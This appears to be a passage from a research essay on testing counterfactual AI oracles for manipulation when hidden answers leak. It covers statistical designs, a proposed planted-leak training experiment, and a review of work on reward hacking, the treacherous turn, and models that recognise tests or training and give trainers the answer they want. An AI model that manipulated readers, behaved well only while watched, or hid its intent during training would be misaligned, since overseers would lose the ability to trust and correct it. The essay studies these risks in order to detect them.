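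Counting leaks directly, where possible, takes far fewer episodes. If a server records each access to a hidden answer and leaks occur in 0.1% of episodes, 3,000 episodes give a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, compared with millions for the test on outcomes. But the record covers only the routes the server was set up to monitor. Wager and colleagues used random noise because engineers can't list in advance every way that feedback might arise in a large system. It seems best to count accesses on the known routes and use random answers as a coarse check for the rest.

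The timing of the test also matters. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025), which draws on experiments at the messaging company WeChat, points out that the standard sample-size calculation doesn't ensure that results will hold outside the period of the experiment. If a badly configured script leaked every answer on three days of the year, a test run on other days would miss it.

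### What an undetected leak can still do

Suppose a test with 39,000 episodes per group finds no difference. At the 95% confidence level, the leverage could still be as high as about 0.007. When the oracle reports a probability and is scored with the Brier score, its error is at most half the leverage, so its forecasts should be within about 0.35 percentage points of the actual probability, as long as readers respond gradually and in much the same way to every question.

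We can't conclude much about written reports from the same result. No finite test can show that the leak rate is exactly zero, and even a leak far too small to measure can determine which of two equally accurate reports scores higher.

Like the test, reinforcement learning needs a number of scored episodes that grows with 1/ε² before the reward for slanting answers matches the noise. So if operators can't detect a leak over a whole training run, the oracle would often struggle to learn from it too. That difficulty doesn't protect against an oracle that already knows about leaks and wants a high score.

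The other gap is the answers that the random draw never produces. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that randomised predictions reveal only the effects of predictions that the randomisation could have produced. In practice, it also has to produce them often enough. If a quadrillion reports were equally accurate, a million random draws would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including the most persuasive one, which a perfect score-maximiser would choose.

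Operators can do better by drawing from texts that are likely to affect the outcome. They could ask skilled writers or another model for the most persuasive accurate reports they can produce, then choose at random between those and dull ones. They could also choose at random among many reports sampled from the oracle, which would test the styles it actually uses. Both methods give only a lower limit on how much an answer could move the outcome, because a better writer might move it more.

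### Hold-out groups for medical risk scores

Medical statisticians have developed a design much like erasure for a similar problem. Doctors treat patients whose risk scores are high, and the treatment lowers their risk. If statisticians then update the score using these patients' outcomes, it will underestimate the danger to future patients who may not get the treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) includes this problem in its survey of such feedback.

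*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes leaving a random group of patients without a risk score and updating the score from their outcomes alone. Doctors still treat these patients as usual. The updated score then estimates a patient's risk when nobody has seen a score, just as a counterfactual oracle forecasts the outcome when nobody reads its answer.

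Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. A population of five million has about 400,000 pregnancies in five years. They estimate that the best hold-out group contains 10,271 of these pregnancies (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6%. A second method gives 13,313, or about 3.3%. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases is almost the same for both, at 8,172 and 8,164. The figures come from published statistics and synthetic data, and no hospital has tested them with an actual hold-out group.

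The size of the group balances two harms. Women in it go without the score, so doctors allocate aspirin to them less accurately, but if the group is too small, the updated score will be less accurate for everyone else. Under typical assumptions about how quickly a score improves with data, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a country four times as large needs a group only twice as large. Operators face a similar tradeoff when choosing how often to erase an oracle's answers, since each erasure provides a training episode but leaves somebody without an answer.

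Operators need to choose at random which episodes to erase. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that judging a model on all patients mixes in the effects of treatment, while judging it only on untreated patients is misleading because doctors don't choose at random whom to treat. A randomised control group avoids both problems. For an oracle, comparing erased episodes with read ones measures how much publishing an answer changes the outcome. It doesn't measure how often hidden answers leak, so the operators also need random substitution.

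### How far a search engine moves clicks

Researchers have measured the influence of a real ranking system in much the same way. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) studied performative power, which is the most that a platform could change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm. They asked how many clicks a website loses when a search engine moves it down the page. They took this question from the Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service.

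They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of each search before the user saw them. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Nearly all were on Google. The top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when swapped with the second. Swapping it with the third lowered its share by 27 percentage points. In searches where Google showed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place, combined with the presence of boxes and advertisements, cut its clicks by 66%.

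These large effects come from rankings that people saw, so they correspond to Δ and not to leverage under a leak. By the sample-size formula, detecting the drop from 43% to 24% would take about 90 searches per arrangement, if searches were independent. If the new arrangement had reached users in only 1% of the searches assigned to it, as a leaked answer might, the same experiment would have needed over a million.

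The experiment also gives only a lower bound on Google's power, because performative power is defined by the most effective change available and the researchers tried six fairly mild ones. A lower bound may be enough for a regulator in an antitrust case, who only has to show that the platform has substantial influence. An operator who wants to call an oracle safe needs an upper bound, which is much harder to get from experiments.

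### Spillover between groups

All these comparisons assume that the treatment of one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. Forecasts can easily violate it. Suppose a leaked prediction of 25 for one company makes investors more optimistic about all 26 companies. If the operators compare companies on the same day, those with 25 on file and those with 0 on file do equally well, so the operators miss the leak.

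One remedy is to randomise whole groups. The operators could file 25 for every company on some days and 0 for every company on others, then compare the days. This takes more episodes because the same news affects all the companies at once. If m questions share a draw and the outcomes of any two have correlation ρ, the number of episodes needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 26 companies and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 3.5. If effects last into the next day, the operators would need to use longer blocks of days or leave gaps between them.

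In their work on census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that, with spillover, changing one person's prediction has a different effect from deploying a new model that changes everyone's. If an oracle seeks a good score on a single question, the effect of that one answer is what matters. If it adds up its scores across 26 companies, or if operators choose between whole models, the combined effect of all the answers matters, and that could be much larger.

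In medicine, spillover can come through doctors who use a risk score, since they may learn which patients it flags and apply the lesson to patients in the hold-out group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having some doctors see only held-out patients and others see only scored ones. They also suggest giving held-out patients a score based on no data, such as one from expert opinion, and not telling the doctors who is in which group. This placebo score plays much the same role as the random answer in an oracle's file.

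Users in the search experiment might have noticed odd results and changed how they searched. To reduce this risk, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes to the results small, showed users the same arrangement when they repeated a search, and discarded the first four days of each participant's clicks. The European Commission had to stop its own earlier experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

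Updating a model during a test also links cases, because the outcomes of earlier cases change the predictions for later ones. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) finds that clinical models that hospitals keep revising break the assumption that cases don't affect one another. It develops a method that compares patients just above and just below the score at which doctors act. Operators of an oracle can more simply stop updating it until the test is over.

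## What behaviour at small leaks shows about larger ones

A test at a small leak rate is fairly safe, because few hidden answers reach anyone. Its usefulness depends on whether the result still holds when the oracle has more influence. Influence can grow because more answers leak, because readers trust the oracle more, or because the operators replace it with a more capable model. An operator who finds no manipulation at a leak rate of 1% would like to conclude that there would be little at 10%.

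### The continuity view and the threshold view

On the continuity view, a weak oracle with little influence can be used to predict what a strong one will do. The leak rate changes only the size of the incentive, so it should change only the size of the behaviour. The bound that Oesterheld and colleagues proved for reported probabilities supports this view, since it shrinks in proportion to leverage. Some evidence from training on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes it behave badly in general, also supports it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that this misalignment mostly grows gradually as the model fits its training examples better.

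On the threshold view, manipulation is a strategy that an oracle either uses or doesn't. If the oracle has too little influence or ability, manipulation loses it more score than it gains, so it stays honest. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong enough. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) puts the idea in economic terms. It conjectures, without proof, that as an agent becomes more capable, the return on manipulating its evaluation grows relative to the return on real work, so the agent shifts effort towards manipulation even though its objective hasn't changed. If the conjecture is right, an oracle could pass every early test without hiding anything, because it had nothing to gain from manipulation at the time.

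If continuity holds, distortion is proportional to the leak rate when the leak is small, and an operator who can measure that slope can forecast the rest of the curve. If there is a threshold, the curve is flat near zero whether or not the oracle would manipulate at higher leak rates.

Finding no manipulation at a small leak therefore gives only limited reassurance about larger ones. Suppose an operator initially assigns a 50% chance that the oracle would never manipulate, a 25% chance that it would manipulate in proportion to the leak, and a 25% chance that it would manipulate only above a 10% leak rate. A test at a 1% leak rate, with an 80% chance of detecting proportional manipulation, finds none. The operator's estimate of the chance that the oracle would manipulate at a high leak rate should then fall only from 50% to 37.5%. Even a test certain to detect proportional manipulation would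 lower it only to 33%.

In theory, each view is right about a different kind of answer. As the leak grows, the best number to report changes smoothly unless readers react abruptly, while the best written report changes all at once when the leak reaches c/(c + d). Here c is the accuracy that manipulation loses when nobody reads the answer, and d is the accuracy it gains when somebody does. If c is zero, neither view is right, because even the smallest leak makes full manipulation the best answer.

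### An experiment with planted leaks

None of the training experiments described so far varied the share of hidden answers that leak. Researchers could vary it in a simulated world. Because they would write the rules for how readers react, they could calculate the honest answer, the best-scoring answer and the switching point for every question.

The experiment would train separate copies of one pretrained model by reinforcement learning, at leak rates of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every copy would get the same questions in the same order, with the same settings and the same number of scored episodes. When an episode leaks, the simulated readers see the answer and react to it. Otherwise the answer has no effect on the outcome.

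The copy trained at a leak rate of 0 shows what the model does out of habit. The copy trained at a rate of 1 is an ordinary oracle and shows whether the model can learn to manipulate these readers at all. If it can't, honest answers from the copy trained at 0.01 reveal nothing about the leak.

The leaks should be nested, so an episode that leaks at one rate also leaks at every higher rate. Copies trained at neighbouring rates then differ only in the added leaks. Each repeat of the experiment should draw a new set of leaks, because it may matter which episodes leak as well as how many. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, training on one 5% subset of the bad examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another produced only 20%.

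Half of the questions would ask for a probability, such as the chance that a concert sells out. For these, the researchers would measure the gap between the report and the probability it brings about, counting it as positive when the report errs in the direction that raises the score. A poor forecaster also makes large errors, but they fall on both sides and roughly cancel in the average. The researchers have to compare the report with the probability after the leak, because leaks change the honest answer too. For the company with a baseline profit of 6, for example, the fixed point at a 10% leak rate is 6.19, so an oracle that predicts 6.19 isn't manipulating anyone.

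The other questions would offer two prepared reports that are equally accurate when nobody reads them. When people do read them, one report leads them to act in a way that makes its forecast come true. The researchers would measure how often each copy chooses that report. Since a model may prefer one style of writing, they should swap the readers' reactions to the two reports in half of the repeats, so that a preference for one style raises the measure as often as it lowers it.

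Some pairs should include a small loss of accuracy, to test whether training switches at the leak rates the formula predicts. With a gain of 0.2 points, accuracy losses of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 put the switching points at leak rates of 0.5%, 4.8% and 20%, each between two of the planted rates.

Each leak rate needs many repeats with different random starts. If all 20 runs at one rate stay honest, up to 14% of such runs could still be manipulative, at 95% confidence. With 80 honest runs the limit falls to 3.7%, but 80 runs at each of seven rates makes 560 training runs, which would be practical only with a small model.

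Short training can also make it look as if manipulation begins only above some threshold leak rate. For two equally accurate reports and a gain of 0.2 points, the earlier estimate was that the incentive's cumulative effect matches the noise after about 4/ε² scored episodes, where ε is the leak rate. After n episodes, the effect therefore exceeds the noise only at leak rates above roughly 2/√n, which is 1% for 40,000 episodes. The results would look flat below 1% and rise above it, even though the manipulative report has the higher expected score at every positive leak rate.

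Training some copies four times as long would test whether the bend at 1% is a real switching point. A real one would stay there, so a move to 0.5% would mean the bend reflected how fast the model learns. The researchers could also remove the noise by rewarding each answer with its exact expected score, which they can calculate because they wrote the rules. Copies trained this way would show where the incentive changes, and comparing them with the ordinary copies would show how much of the incentive training picks up from noisy scores.

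### Four curves the results could follow

The table gives invented examples of four possible results for the written reports. Each percentage is the share of questions on which the oracle chooses the manipulative report.

| Leak rate | Line through zero | Flat, then rising | Step | Jump just above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
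| 0.05 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At leak rates up to 1%, the line, the step and the flat-then-rising curve are within two percentage points of each other. An operator who tests only these rates could, given enough training, rule out a jump just above zero, but would struggle to tell the other three apart. The step and the flat-then-rising curve differ only at a leak rate of 30%, so if the researchers saw no manipulation up to 10%, they would want extra copies at 15%, 20% and 25%.

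A curve that fits all seven points may still be useless for forecasting. Fitting each curve only to the results up to 5% and checking its predictions for 10%, 30% and 100% would be a better test, because operators who test at small leaks are making that kind of prediction.

Such a forecast can fail even when behaviour changes smoothly. In the concert example, the best report under the Brier score is too high by 0.04 percentage points at a leak rate of 0.001 and by 0.4 points at 0.01. A straight line through those values gives an error of 40 points at a leak rate of 1, but the actual error is zero because the oracle reports that a sell-out is certain and the report comes true. Researchers should therefore record the outcome as well as the error, since at a leak rate of 1 the oracle raises the chance of a sell-out by ten points with no error in its report.

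Effects in training can also rise and then fall. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares four kinds of bad training examples by how openly harmful they are. Insecure code, the least explicit, produced almost no general misalignment. The misalignment rate was 21.7% for bad medical advice, 13.9% for risky financial advice, and 6.4% for advice on extreme sports, the most explicit. Explicitness isn't a leak rate, and the four kinds differ in other ways too, but the researchers shouldn't assume that more of a bad influence always has a larger effect.

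### Why a smooth average doesn't settle the matter

Even a straight line through zero wouldn't establish the continuity view. Suppose the questions' switching points are spread evenly between leak rates of 0 and 0.5. A leak rate of 0.05 is above the switching points of 10% of the questions, so the oracle manipulates on those. At 0.1 it manipulates on 20%, and at 0.3 on 60%. The average matches the line through zero in the table, even though the oracle switches directly from complete honesty to full manipulation on each question.

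Statisticians who study poisons and medicines know this pattern well. In a test of an insecticide, each insect has a tolerance, the smallest dose that kills it. No insect is partly dead, but the share killed rises smoothly with the dose because tolerances vary. The curve for the whole group describes how the tolerances are distributed, and statisticians call this the tolerance distribution. For an oracle the leak rate is the dose, and the switching points are the tolerances:

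share of questions manipulated at leak rate ε = F(ε)

F(ε) is the share of questions whose switching point lies below ε. A test at a leak rate of 1% can reveal only the questions that switch below 1%. If 2% of questions do, the other 98% might have switching points spread evenly between 1% and 50%, or all at 20%, or they might never switch because the oracle gains nothing from having its answers to them read.

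Extrapolating from low leak rates therefore requires an assumption about the shape of F. Suppose an experiment finds manipulation on 0.2% of questions at a leak rate of 0.1%, and on 2% at a leak rate of 1%. Dose-response studies often use a normal or logistic distribution on a logarithmic scale of dose. Fitted to these two results, the normal distribution predicts manipulation on 20% of questions at a leak rate of 30%, and the logistic predicts 39%. An even spread also fits both results and predicts 60%.

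Operators can avoid this by planting leaks larger than any they expect in use. F never falls as the leak rate rises, so if an oracle chooses honestly on every question at a planted rate of 30%, none of those questions has a switching point below 30%. The inference holds only for that model and those readers, and only if the model trained long enough to learn from the leak.

Smooth averages also hide abrupt changes elsewhere in machine learning. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how well language models predicted individual tokens (words or pieces of words) over more than 110 training runs. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a single token typically stayed flat, dropped within a short stretch of training, and went flat again. The shape of the average depended mainly on when these drops happened. *How Do Large Language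 Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar effect when models make repeated attempts at a problem. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails drops exponentially with more attempts, but the average over many problems improves more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems are extremely hard.

Repeating each question over many training runs and examining the results question by question can show whether manipulation begins abruptly or gradually as the leak rate rises. For example, 100 questions over 20 runs at a leak rate of 5% might produce 200 manipulative answers out of 2,000. If each question has its own leak rate at which the answers switch to manipulation, about ten questions will have manipulative answers in all 20 runs and the other ninety will have none. If the change is gradual on every question, each will have about two manipulative answers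 in 20 runs, and a question with 20 would be extremely unlikely.

The runs may also differ from one another. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that a single run can mislead. They took a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its final layers to random values and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better.

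That experiment is a good template for planted leaks because it varies the share of one kind of training data and repeats each setting many times. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two groups were real, using Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest single-peaked distribution. They rejected a single peak (p < 0.001), even when they measured the model's loss instead of counting right answers.

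In the planted-leak experiment, two manipulative answers in 20 runs could come from two copies that always manipulate on that question, or from 20 copies that each do so a tenth of the time. Asking every trained copy the same question many times would show which is true. Each copy seems likely to manipulate either always or never, because the models with a memory across games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* almost always kept using the planted exploit once they had found it.

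If copies behave this way, they should disagree most near a question's switching point, where the two answers earn nearly the same reward and noise determines which one training strengthens. Longer training would narrow the range of leak rates over which they disagree.

### What the model believes about being read

A planted leak changes the rewards, but an oracle that wants a high score may act on the leak rate it believes in rather than the actual one. If it wrongly believes its answers are perfectly hidden, it might answer honestly in a test and stop doing so once it learns otherwise.

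Researchers can separate the two influences by varying the stated and actual leak rates independently. The instructions might state a leak rate of 0, 1% or 100%, while the actual rate takes each of the seven planted values. If manipulation rises with the actual rate while the stated rate stays the same, the model has learned from the reward for influence. If manipulation rises with the stated rate among copies trained without any leak, the model is responding to its instructions, and lowering the actual leak rate won't stop the manipulation.

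A model may not believe its instructions. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told in the prompt that they were serving real users still judged the situation to be a test between 15% and 55% of the time. Text in the style of an AI researcher made them more suspicious. The planted-leak experiment therefore also needs to measure belief, for instance by asking the model, in a separate copy of each conversation, how likely it is that someone will read the answer.

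Reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion would miss many cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks in six models for an internal signal that distinguishes tests from real use. The models generally had such a signal, but more than 93% of their responses did not mention being tested.

Recent models recognise tests fairly well when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from safety and ability tests and some from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major developers did better than its predecessors. Some of this may reflect writing style, since 11% of the variation in ratings of real transcripts depended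 on which model had written them.

Models may be able to recognise training too. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal activity of eight models during one of two sentences, then asked the models which sentence was affected. Every model reached about 80% accuracy or more when the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. One of the disturbances, dropout, switches off random parts of a network, and developers normally use it only during training. A model that can detect dropout might therefore recognise that it is being trained even when nothing in the text indicates it.

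Fornasiere and colleagues explain why a model might behave differently as a result, but they don't show that any does, and many recent language models are trained without dropout. A model whose answer differs from the one its trainers want can avoid being changed by giving their answer during training and its own later. The researchers also cite 2026 reports in which Anthropic says its models can tell training from deployment, and they say similar remarks apply to OpenAI's models.

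The evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour is stronger. Li and colleagues summarise experiments in which strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signal for being tested changed its behaviour on safety questions. The direction of the change is hard to predict, since recognising a test might make a model behave better because it is being watched, or worse because a simulated world has no real victims. A simulated world with planted leaks could produce either reaction, so its questions should be as similar as possible to the ones operators really ask.

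For an oracle, the most dangerous thing to recognise would be which hidden answers are going to leak. Suppose some clue is present in 80% of episodes that leak and in 10% of those that don't, and the oracle exaggerates only when it sees the clue. It then gains d in 80% of leaked episodes and loses c in just 10% of the others, so exaggerating pays when

0.8 · ε · d > 0.1 · (1 − ε) · c

For the exaggerated concert report, with c = 0.05 and d = 0.2, this lowers the switching point from 20% to about 3%. The studies of test recognition don't show that any model can tell whether a particular answer will be read, because they cover tests and training in general. Adding such a clue to only some runs of the planted-leak experiment could test this.

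### How ability moves the switching point

A more capable model could write a manipulative report that is nearly as accurate as the honest one and influences readers more. That lowers c and raises d, so the switching point moves towards zero. The first row below repeats the figures from the concert report, and the figures in the other rows are invented.

| Writer of the manipulative report | Cost c | Gain d | Switching point |
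|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.3 | 3.2% |
| Very strong model | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.25% |

At a steady leak rate of 1%, the first two models earn the most reward by being honest, while the third earns the most by manipulating. An operator who tested the first two at 1% would get accurate results but would be wrong to apply them to the third.

Greater ability can also raise the switching point, because a stronger model makes better honest forecasts. If the honest concert report scored 0.80 instead of 0.70, while the exaggerated one still scored 0.65 unread and 0.90 read, c would be 0.15, d would be 0.10, and the switching point would rise from 20% to 60%.

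Experiments on reward hacking give some support to this more hopeful case. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' results on visible tests with their results on hidden tests of the same program. A large gap suggests an agent has fitted its code to the visible tests. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, although even the strongest had one. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that had begun to solve problems honestly went back to cheating sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions counted in each training step. When the problems were easier, one of the two models never went back to cheating. Both results fit the idea that a model cheats less when honest work earns high reward. But some questions about the future will stay hard for any forecaster, and on those a stronger model may improve more at persuasion than at prediction.

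The best-known evidence for abrupt change comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained networks of different sizes in four simulated settings, including traffic control and epidemic policy, using nine rewards that each differed slightly from the true goal. With five of the rewards, larger networks did worse on the true goal, and in four of those cases performance dropped suddenly at a certain size.

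In one traffic case, the goal was short journeys but the reward was high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic behind it a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the average speed high but left its passengers stuck. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change. In the fifth case, on blood-glucose control, behaviour got worse without a sudden jump, so even these experiments don't show a threshold in every case.

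Newer work suggests that a gradual change in probabilities can produce a jump of this kind. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. A model's probability of answering correctly stayed near zero for much of training and then rose sharply, at a time that varied widely between random starts. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did.

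Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks to add and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average over hundreds of runs rose much more gradually. Someone who trained only one network of each size would probably have seen a sharp threshold, at a size where some networks failed and others succeeded.

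These experiments measured useful skills, so applying their results to manipulation is a guess. If manipulation appears in the same way, repeated runs could give an early warning that a single run would miss. If one run in 20 learns to manipulate at a given leak rate or model size, 20 runs have a 64% chance of including at least one that does. The share of manipulative runs might also rise smoothly enough to extrapolate as the leak rate or model size increases, even though each run changes abruptly.

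But this warning is only available when models are large enough to learn the skill. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, one-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers. Below the minimum size for a skill, more repeats don't help. If manipulation has such a minimum, experiments on models too small to reach it will find no manipulation at any leak rate.
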